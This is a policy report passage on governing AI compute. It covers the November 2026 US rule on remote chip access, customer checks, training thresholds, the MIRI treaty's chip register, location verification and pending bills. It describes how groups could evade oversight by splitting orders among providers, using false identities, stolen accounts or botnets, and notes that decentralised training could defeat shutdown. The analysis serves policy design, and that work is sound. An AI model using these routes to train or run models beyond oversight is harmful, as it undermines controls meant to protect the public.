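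The ratio overstates the waste, because other agencies also use the bank reports and some criminals may avoid banks because of them. A rule limited to large orders of chips would also produce far fewer reports. If each customer rented 325 H100-equivalents, there would be only about 48,000 customers to check, even if they rented the whole 2025 world stock of 15.7 million.

Cato's argument is stronger where the activity is cheap and common. In its example, a security tester for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang send a model the same request. An AI company could tell them apart only by collecting a lot of information about both, and thieves would want files showing which companies were testing which systems. Cato accepts identity checks when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable models. The same reasoning supports checks on large chip orders, which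 come from few customers.

### The November 2026 rule

US export controls already prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent the chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. One such supplier is Megaspeed International, according to the Associated Press (2026).

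Under the new rule, anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a US licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. TPP (total processing performance) is the measure of chip power used in US export law. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela among them.

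The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

In practice the rule makes chip sellers responsible for their customers' identity checks. A seller must obtain evidence that a foreign data centre screens its own customers, including for indirect ownership or control from a restricted country. If the data centre does not supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre serves, for example, a Singaporean company that is training a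 model for a Chinese one.

If a data centre begins to supply a restricted company with more than the threshold after the sale, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this applies to chips already installed. Data centres that already have such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The only general exception is for systems that solely rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops.

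### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the result is the same. The number of H100s at the threshold is therefore

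12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and at 30 percent about 1.8 × 10^24. Renting them for that long at $2.95 per chip per hour would cost $4.8 million. Only 334 B200s or 223 B300s reach the same TPP. The B300 has a high TPP because its 4-bit arithmetic is very fast. That speed is more useful for running models than for training them, so the threshold allows somewhat less training on B300s than on H100s.

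The next table compares the threshold with hardware from earlier in the report. None of the groups that used this hardware came from a restricted country, so the rule would not have applied to them.

| Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, average of 16.9 sites with eight B200s each | 4.9 million | 41% |
| 325 H100s, for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 5.1 million | 43% |
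| 512 H100s, Amazon's largest short reservation | 8.1 million | 68% |
| 1,024 H200s, for South Korea's A.X K1 | 16.2 million | 135% |
| 512 B200s, for A.X K2 | 18.4 million | 154% |
| 50,000 H200s, SpaceX's spare cluster | 792 million | 6,600% |

The limit is fairly strict by the standards of US export policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that the new rule formally repeals, let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the limit is still higher than anything a small group is likely to rent.

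The threshold also limits computing speed but not how long a company can use the chips. A restricted company could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro by running 757 rented H100s for about 380 days. The delay would matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not to a group that wants one particular ability.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether the rule requires a data centre operator to combine the computing power it supplies to separate restricted companies. If it does, ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. The February deadline applies to data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power, a phrase the rule does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests reading it as more than 12 million TPP. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and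 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises the industry to comment on the threshold and the method of counting.

### Whom the rule misses

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because it regulates only exports and transfers within foreign countries. As the rule is worded, a Chinese company barred from renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them from a data centre in the United States, unless another restriction or the provider's own policy prevented it.

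The new data-centre control also does not cover most of the world's customers. A group in Germany or Brazil with no ties to a restricted country can rent any number of chips without triggering it, whatever the group intends to do with them. The control refers to companies, so it may not cover a few individuals in Russia who have not formed one, although sanctions and other export controls might.

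A restricted company's use of computing power may still require a licence below 12 million TPP. BIS says that an older control from 2023 has always required one when such a company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, however small the data centre. A Chinese start-up using 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre would be far below the new threshold but above the older one. Morrison Foerster call BIS's account of the earlier law contestable, and many operators had understood that law differently.

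### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have had the legal power to issue the whole rule. US export law covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of them. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS had not broadly regulated remote access, though it had issued a warning about advanced chips in 2025.

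The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power it lacks to regulate remote access. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access as well as exports and transfers, so that BIS could issue licences for it and punish violations. The House passed the bill in January 2026. The following month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to pass the version introduced by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026). The Senate had not done so by mid-November. If it does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

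The campaign for the bill may have made the rule harder to defend in court. In June FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for a tougher policy towards China, argued that the bill was needed because BIS had no authority to require licences for training on rented chips. BIS also supported the bill. A company that challenges the rule can cite both as evidence that even those who wanted such controls thought a new law was necessary. The government could answer that it is regulating the chips and the people who possess them, and that the rental service matters only as the way those people use the chips.

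A new law could also close the gap for American data centres, since the authority to control remote access would not depend on a chip having left the country. But the Act would only authorise controls, and BIS would still have to write them. FDD Action describes the Act's targets as users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the Act would probably still not cover small groups elsewhere.

### Four renters

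Suppose four people each want to rent 325 H100s for 90 days, enough for 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the likely result under each rule, treating the 2024 proposal as if it had become law.

| Renter | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest small company | Must prove its identity if foreign, or its nationality if American | No licence, but a foreign data centre may ask who owns it |
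| Customer with a false identity | Refused if the provider checks well | Order is below the threshold, so the lie is rarely needed |
| Customer who splits the order | Each provider knows the name and its own share | Each share is further below the threshold |
| Thief using someone's account | Treated as the account's owner | Treated as the account's owner |

An honest company spending $2 million on chips would lose a little time, since it already has to show a salesperson that it can pay, and providing ownership papers adds little to that. The 2024 proposal would burden small foreign customers more, because they would need to pass a check even for a server that costs a few dollars. Under the November rule, a small Chinese company is likely to have the most trouble. Its order is lawful if it uses less than half of the data centre, but an operator unsure how to count its customers may find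 it simpler to turn the company away.

The 2024 proposal was best suited to catching false identities. The provider would compare the customer's documents, payment details and login locations, and a mismatch would justify refusing the account. The weak point is the exemption for Americans, since a foreigner who passed as one would avoid the rest of the requirements. The proposal asked for "reasonable due diligence" on claims to be American and left the method to the provider. Under the November rule, a false identity matters only to a restricted company that wants more than the threshold or most of a data centre. The rule is strict with data centres that refuse to answer questions, but a seller who receives complete and convincing false answers has no obvious reason for suspicion.

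Neither rule does much to stop a thief who takes over a customer's account, because the account has already been verified. The login records in the 2024 proposal might help investigators afterwards. The proposal's definition of infrastructure seems to exclude closed AI models reached with stolen keys, because the keys give no control over the machine.

The 2024 proposal made its most useful measures against thieves optional. A provider could be excused from identifying customers if it ran an approved programme for deterring abuse. The programme would have to look for warning signs, such as unusual activity or a report that someone had taken over an account, and respond by contacting the customer, changing passwords or suspending the account. Those measures would have helped the victims of stolen accounts in 2026 more than checking the owner's identity again. A combined rule could drop the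 exemption and require both customer identification and an abuse-deterrence programme.

### Sharing information between providers

Splitting an order is the hardest of the four cases, because every provider may follow the rules without knowing how much the customer has rented in total. Five providers could each rent about 65 H100s to the same customer. Under Epoch AI's rule for decentralised training, training across five sites takes about 1.4 times as much compute as training at one, which would raise the rent for 10^24 FLOP from $2.1 million to about $2.8 million. A group that only wanted to run copies of a finished model would not need the extra compute.

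The November rule partly addresses this. It adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if only the internet connects them. One operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across its own buildings. It is less clear whether the definition covers a customer who combines machines from five unconnected, competing companies. Even if it does, a licence is needed only when somebody knows about the arrangement, and each company sees only its own part.

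Someone would have to compare the providers' records, which the 2024 proposal allowed to a limited extent. Providers had to keep identity records confidential, but could share "threat information" with other American providers or an industry consortium. This exception would cover a warning about a customer caught in fraud, which could have helped Microsoft and Amazon if either had recognised Parks early. It probably would not cover an order for 65 chips from a customer who has done nothing wrong.

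The proposal also encouraged providers to join a consortium that would develop "privacy-preserving" ways to share data. In principle, each provider could use a shared secret key to convert its customers' verified identity numbers into codes, and the consortium could look for codes that appeared at several providers. It would then add up only those customers' orders, without needing to see the full customer lists. But joining the consortium counted towards an exemption from identifying customers, so the providers most willing to share data might have had fewer verified identities to compare.

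Since 2001, the Patriot Act has given American banks a legal basis for such exchanges by protecting them from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. A similar law could protect cloud providers. The Stored Communications Act is less of an obstacle to sharing information with other companies than to reporting it to the government, because its limits on disclosure to companies are looser. European privacy law would be a greater obstacle, and providers may not want competitors to learn who their large customers are.

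Matching would catch a customer who used one real name everywhere, but not one who gave each provider a different false name, unless the identity checks were good enough to detect the false names first. It would also have to include the specialist clouds and marketplaces, and providers outside the United States. The 2024 proposal covered foreign providers only when they resold American services.

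## Training thresholds and chip registers

Customer checks depend on who is renting the chips. Lawmakers can also regulate the training run or the chips themselves. A training threshold sets duties or bans for runs above a certain number of FLOP, and a chip register is an official record of who holds chips and where. Two laws with training thresholds are in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability, combines a much lower threshold with a register.

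### Who has to report, and to whom

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. Above that level, developers must carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Article 52 requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission's AI Office supervises them. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, it can classify the model on its own initiative, but it first has to learn that the model exists. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties fall on developers who put a model on the European market, so a group that trained one in secret and kept it to itself would probably not have to report it.

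SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they do not have to announce a training run. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A small group that somehow reached 10^26 FLOP and published nothing would break the law without risking that penalty.

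The MIRI treaty is far stricter, though no government has adopted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Governments would have to report any planned run above 10^22 FLOP to an international technical body, along with the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

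The treaty's register would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to compile it, including locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Owners would have to keep these clusters in facilities open to inspection. The limit is meant to make large runs on unregistered chips too slow to be worthwhile. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP and about two and a half weeks to perform 10^22. Scher and colleagues give one week for 10^22, assuming that the chips run at peak speed. The November 2026 export rule's limit is 47 times higher, at about 758 H100s.

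If nobody reported a run, the treaty's members would have to find it through intelligence work, informers and inspections. A government that discovered one on its territory would have to halt and report it. Under the treaty, members would presume that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The coalition could respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then with other means of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

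Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which name thresholds. Their bans on training start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of them would also regulate clusters by speed, one from 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and the other from 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s). Only the lower threshold would cover a group with 325 H100s.

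A threshold can also depend on what the model is for. The 2023 US executive order, which Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to Rahman. Renting the chips for a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $210,000, which a small group could easily afford.

### The earlier cases against the thresholds

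The next table applies the three instruments to amounts of computing from earlier in the report. It treats each amount as one training run on a new model, which overstates what the botnets and Parks could have done, because their machines could not have worked together efficiently.

| Source of computing power | FLOP | MIRI treaty | Share of EU threshold | Share of SB 53 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
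| Rented for $100,000, half kept back | 2.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Rented for $1 million, half kept back | 2.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Rented for $10 million, half kept back | 2.4 × 10^24 | Banned | 24% | 2.4% |
| Botnet of 100,000 PCs for 90 days, middle case | 1.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| The same botnet, high case | 2.1 × 10^24 | Banned | 21% | 2.1% |
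| Folding@home at its peak for 100 days | 1 to 5 × 10^24 | Banned | 10–50% | 1–5% |
| Parks's unpaid cloud use, on 2021 chips | 2 × 10^23 | Needs approval | 2% | 0.2% |
| Stolen account with 325 H100s for a week | 7.6 × 10^22 | Needs approval | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| The same account for 90 days | 9.8 × 10^23 | Needs approval | 10% | 1% |
| $1 million of stolen model use | 2 × 10^22 | Not training | Not training | Not training |

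None of these amounts reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or California's higher one. To reach the European threshold, a group would need to rent about $21 million of H100 time or, in the middle case, infect 8.6 million PCs. Even some professional developers barely reach it. The rough rule for training compute puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3 percent below the threshold, though the extra work that the rule leaves out may well bring the total above it.

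The treaty would cover nearly every case but still miss much of what a small group is likely to do. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 million tokens takes less than a three-hundredth of the compute at which the treaty's approval process begins. But training the same model on 200 billion tokens of another model's answers would take 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. Inference does not count towards any of the three thresholds, so they would not apply to stolen access to a finished model, however large the bill.

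A fixed threshold also allows more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces about the same ability as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. To offset this, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years, and ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well, which is probably the most controversial part of the treaty.

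### Whether decentralised training defeats thresholds

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had doubted compute thresholds since they first came up. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, describes a dilemma. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies until lawmakers have to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Ball's example is GPT-4, which models with 8 billion parameters matched on key tests within 18 months. OpenAI's o1 models added another difficulty, because they gave better answers with more computing time per question, and that time does not count as training.

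Ball expected decentralised training to weaken thresholds further, because a developer could spread a run over many sites and hide its full size from the government. He also objected to customer checks that apply only above a published amount of computing, since customers could stay below it. That objection applies to the training reports in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, but not to its identity checks, which had no minimum size.

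He thought a training network like Folding@home was unlikely, and he did not know whether training would work across data centres with different owners. Such training has since worked for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, though both models are far below the frontier.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more sweeping objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing networks. Most proposals deliberately leave nearly all computers unregulated, though the objection would be strong against a plan to regulate every one.

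Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, took the opposite view, Transformer reported. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even counting all of a company's sites together, and that governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Anyone else trying to build such capacity in secret would need many sites, many scarce chips and new fibre-optic cables between the sites, all of which would be hard to hide. Cloud providers could share information to catch a customer who divided a training run among them.

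The two sides are mostly discussing training runs of different sizes. Heim and Pilz are persuasive about the frontier, where a run takes thousands of times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Their argument is weaker at 10^24 FLOP, because such a run needs only about one in 50,000 of the world's chips and one price index covers 34 providers of H100s. Concentrated ownership therefore helps to enforce California's threshold much more than the treaty's. Transformer warned that a shift to reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips, could make even large runs harder to track.

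Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes from simulations that training on scattered, unregistered hardware could exceed all three thresholds, but that the cost rises steeply with the size of the run.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, describes how such training could weaken government oversight. More groups could develop powerful models, especially if today's open-weight developers stopped releasing theirs. Regulators would find it harder to detect training. Developers could also divide a run among cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold, which the authors call "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. They are unsure how often anyone would attempt it, but think customer identification and workload monitoring are developing too slowly to prevent it.

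Kryś and colleagues also worry about losing the ability to shut a model down. Running an open-weight model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in a data centre that the authorities can order to stop. A network whose machines coordinate among themselves would have no single site that the authorities could order to stop. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no training project had fully achieved this, though several startups were aiming for it. They estimated that companies in the field had raised about $145 million.

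They don't conclude that governments should suppress decentralised training. It could make AI less dependent on a few companies and allow training on private data that never leaves its owner. Models trained this way are still far behind the frontier. If that remains true and society has good defences against misuse, they think governments may not need to intervene. They also expect the biggest companies to adopt any useful improvement quickly, so controls on the supply of chips would still matter.

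*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI instead of using compute as the test. The rules would work much as American law does for banks and insurers. This would avoid the need to revise a FLOP figure every year or two, but it would almost by definition leave out small groups, including any that used a botnet or a stolen account.

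### Registers, inspections and controls on the chips

Rahman rates several ways of detecting undeclared decentralised training. The ratings in the next table assume that the developer owns the chips and is trying to hide them. The last two columns show whether each measure would detect a thief's use of a registered chip or a botnet's use of a gaming card. Rahman does not rate time-limited licences.

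| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Thief on a registered chip | Gaming card in a botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | No | No |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | No | No |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Only if someone involved talks | Only if someone involved talks |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Only if inspectors check the work | No |
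| Time-limited licences | Not rated | Not rated | No | No |

A chip register records who holds each chip and every transfer until the chip is destroyed. It works well against a developer who trains across many sites, because such training is inefficient and therefore needs more chips, most of which would be registered. It would not reveal a thief who logs in remotely, because the chip's owner and location stay the same. The register would help investigators find the owner, but only after someone had noticed the theft by other means.

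Gaming cards would not normally be on the list, but the treaty's wording is broad enough to include them, since it counts any chips that work together over a network and allows for hardware repurposed for AI. In the middle case, a botnet of 100,000 PCs has a combined peak of about 250 H100-equivalents, nearly 16 times the limit. However, its operator would not register it, and the PCs' owners would not know they had anything to register.

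The original treaty measured clusters only by speed, although memory determines how large a model a cluster can hold. To close this gap, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster now needs registering if it exceeds either limit. MIRI first said that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secret training at frontier scale, but Rahman's full paper puts the increase at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

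Every site that contributed to Covenant-72B would have had to register, because a server with eight B200s exceeds both limits. Most research workstations would not have to register. The memory limit doesn't help against botnets, because it counts only the high-bandwidth memory used in data-centre chips, and gaming cards use a cheaper type. A large botnet would exceed the computing limit anyway. The memory limit is also no better than the register for catching thieves, because they use memory that its owner has already declared.

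Whistleblower rewards need no new technology. Rahman rates them highly as a tool against private groups because many people are needed to buy, install and repair scattered hardware, and any of them might report it. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and has recovered billions of dollars. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer the same share of fines for reports of illegal chip exports. BIS would have 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would not reward reports of illegal training, so Rahman proposes a parallel programme for those.

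The high rating would not apply to hijacked computers. Their owners have already installed them and keep them running, so a botnet operator needs few helpers or none. A thief like Parks, who opened his cloud accounts himself, also has no technicians who might inform on him. A reward could still tempt a partner or a customer, and many people on criminal forums might take the money.

Short-notice inspections have long been part of arms control. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Finding one site of a hidden training network could lead inspectors to the others. At a lawful data centre, however, they would find the registered chips in place even if a thief was using them, and with a botnet the only sites to inspect would be the victims' homes.

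Under the treaty, inspectors would monitor what the chips in registered facilities were doing, at first in person and later perhaps with tamper-resistant hardware, to distinguish training from inference. They might notice a thief who trained a model on a registered cluster, because the run would be undeclared, but a thief who only ran a model would probably look like any other user, since the treaty allows inference on existing models. Detecting thefts this way would also require close surveillance of lawful customers' work, whereas the provider could catch many thefts from billing and login records.

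Location checks would help a register stay accurate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes gives an upper limit on the distance. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

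300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in that time. The check is good evidence against smuggling. But a stolen login leaves the chip in the same building, and a hijacked gaming card is still in its owner's house, so both would pass.

Time-limited licences would go further, because a chip would stop working unless the authorities renewed its licence. A related design would let chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. Neither feature exists on current hardware, and owners could not add them to many of the chips already in use. After learning of a theft, the authorities could refuse to renew the licence, but that would also disable the victim's chip, whereas the cloud provider can cut off only the thief and do so much sooner.

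Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic for signs of training is almost useless and advises against it. He has more confidence in tracing large chip purchases through financial records. A group that bought 325 H100s would spend about $16 million and could easily attract attention. Financial investigators would have far less evidence of a botnet or a stolen account, because the criminals buy no AI chips.

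### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most powerful AI models, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange safety evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. It describes duties for AI developers but none for cloud providers or chip owners.

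The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The July version would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside review (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). An earlier draft's binding duties applied only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A similar limit in the final bill would exempt any small group. Trahan's November revision sets no binding federal safety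 standards (Hashim et al.).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This would work for companies that want to sell their models openly, but a group that trained on stolen chips would be unlikely to seek approval. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill also does not require the chips' owner to detect the theft.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft comes closest to regulating compute because it would allow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which computing power is the most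 obvious. But the limits would apply to the company developing the model, and most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the commerce secretary 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would have to tell BIS about violations such as disabled tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chip manufacturers would have to report credible information about diverted chips. The location requirement would affect foreign owners, whose chips would reveal their location, but would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. The duties described in these accounts do not extend to cloud providers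 or their customers.

In early December, the Act had a good chance of becoming law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on the final package.

That package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Those provisions may affect some cloud providers directly.

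The Remote Access Security Act would cover rented computing more broadly. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, it would require licences when remote use of the chips could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Like the customer checks, the licences would do little to stop a thief using someone else's account.
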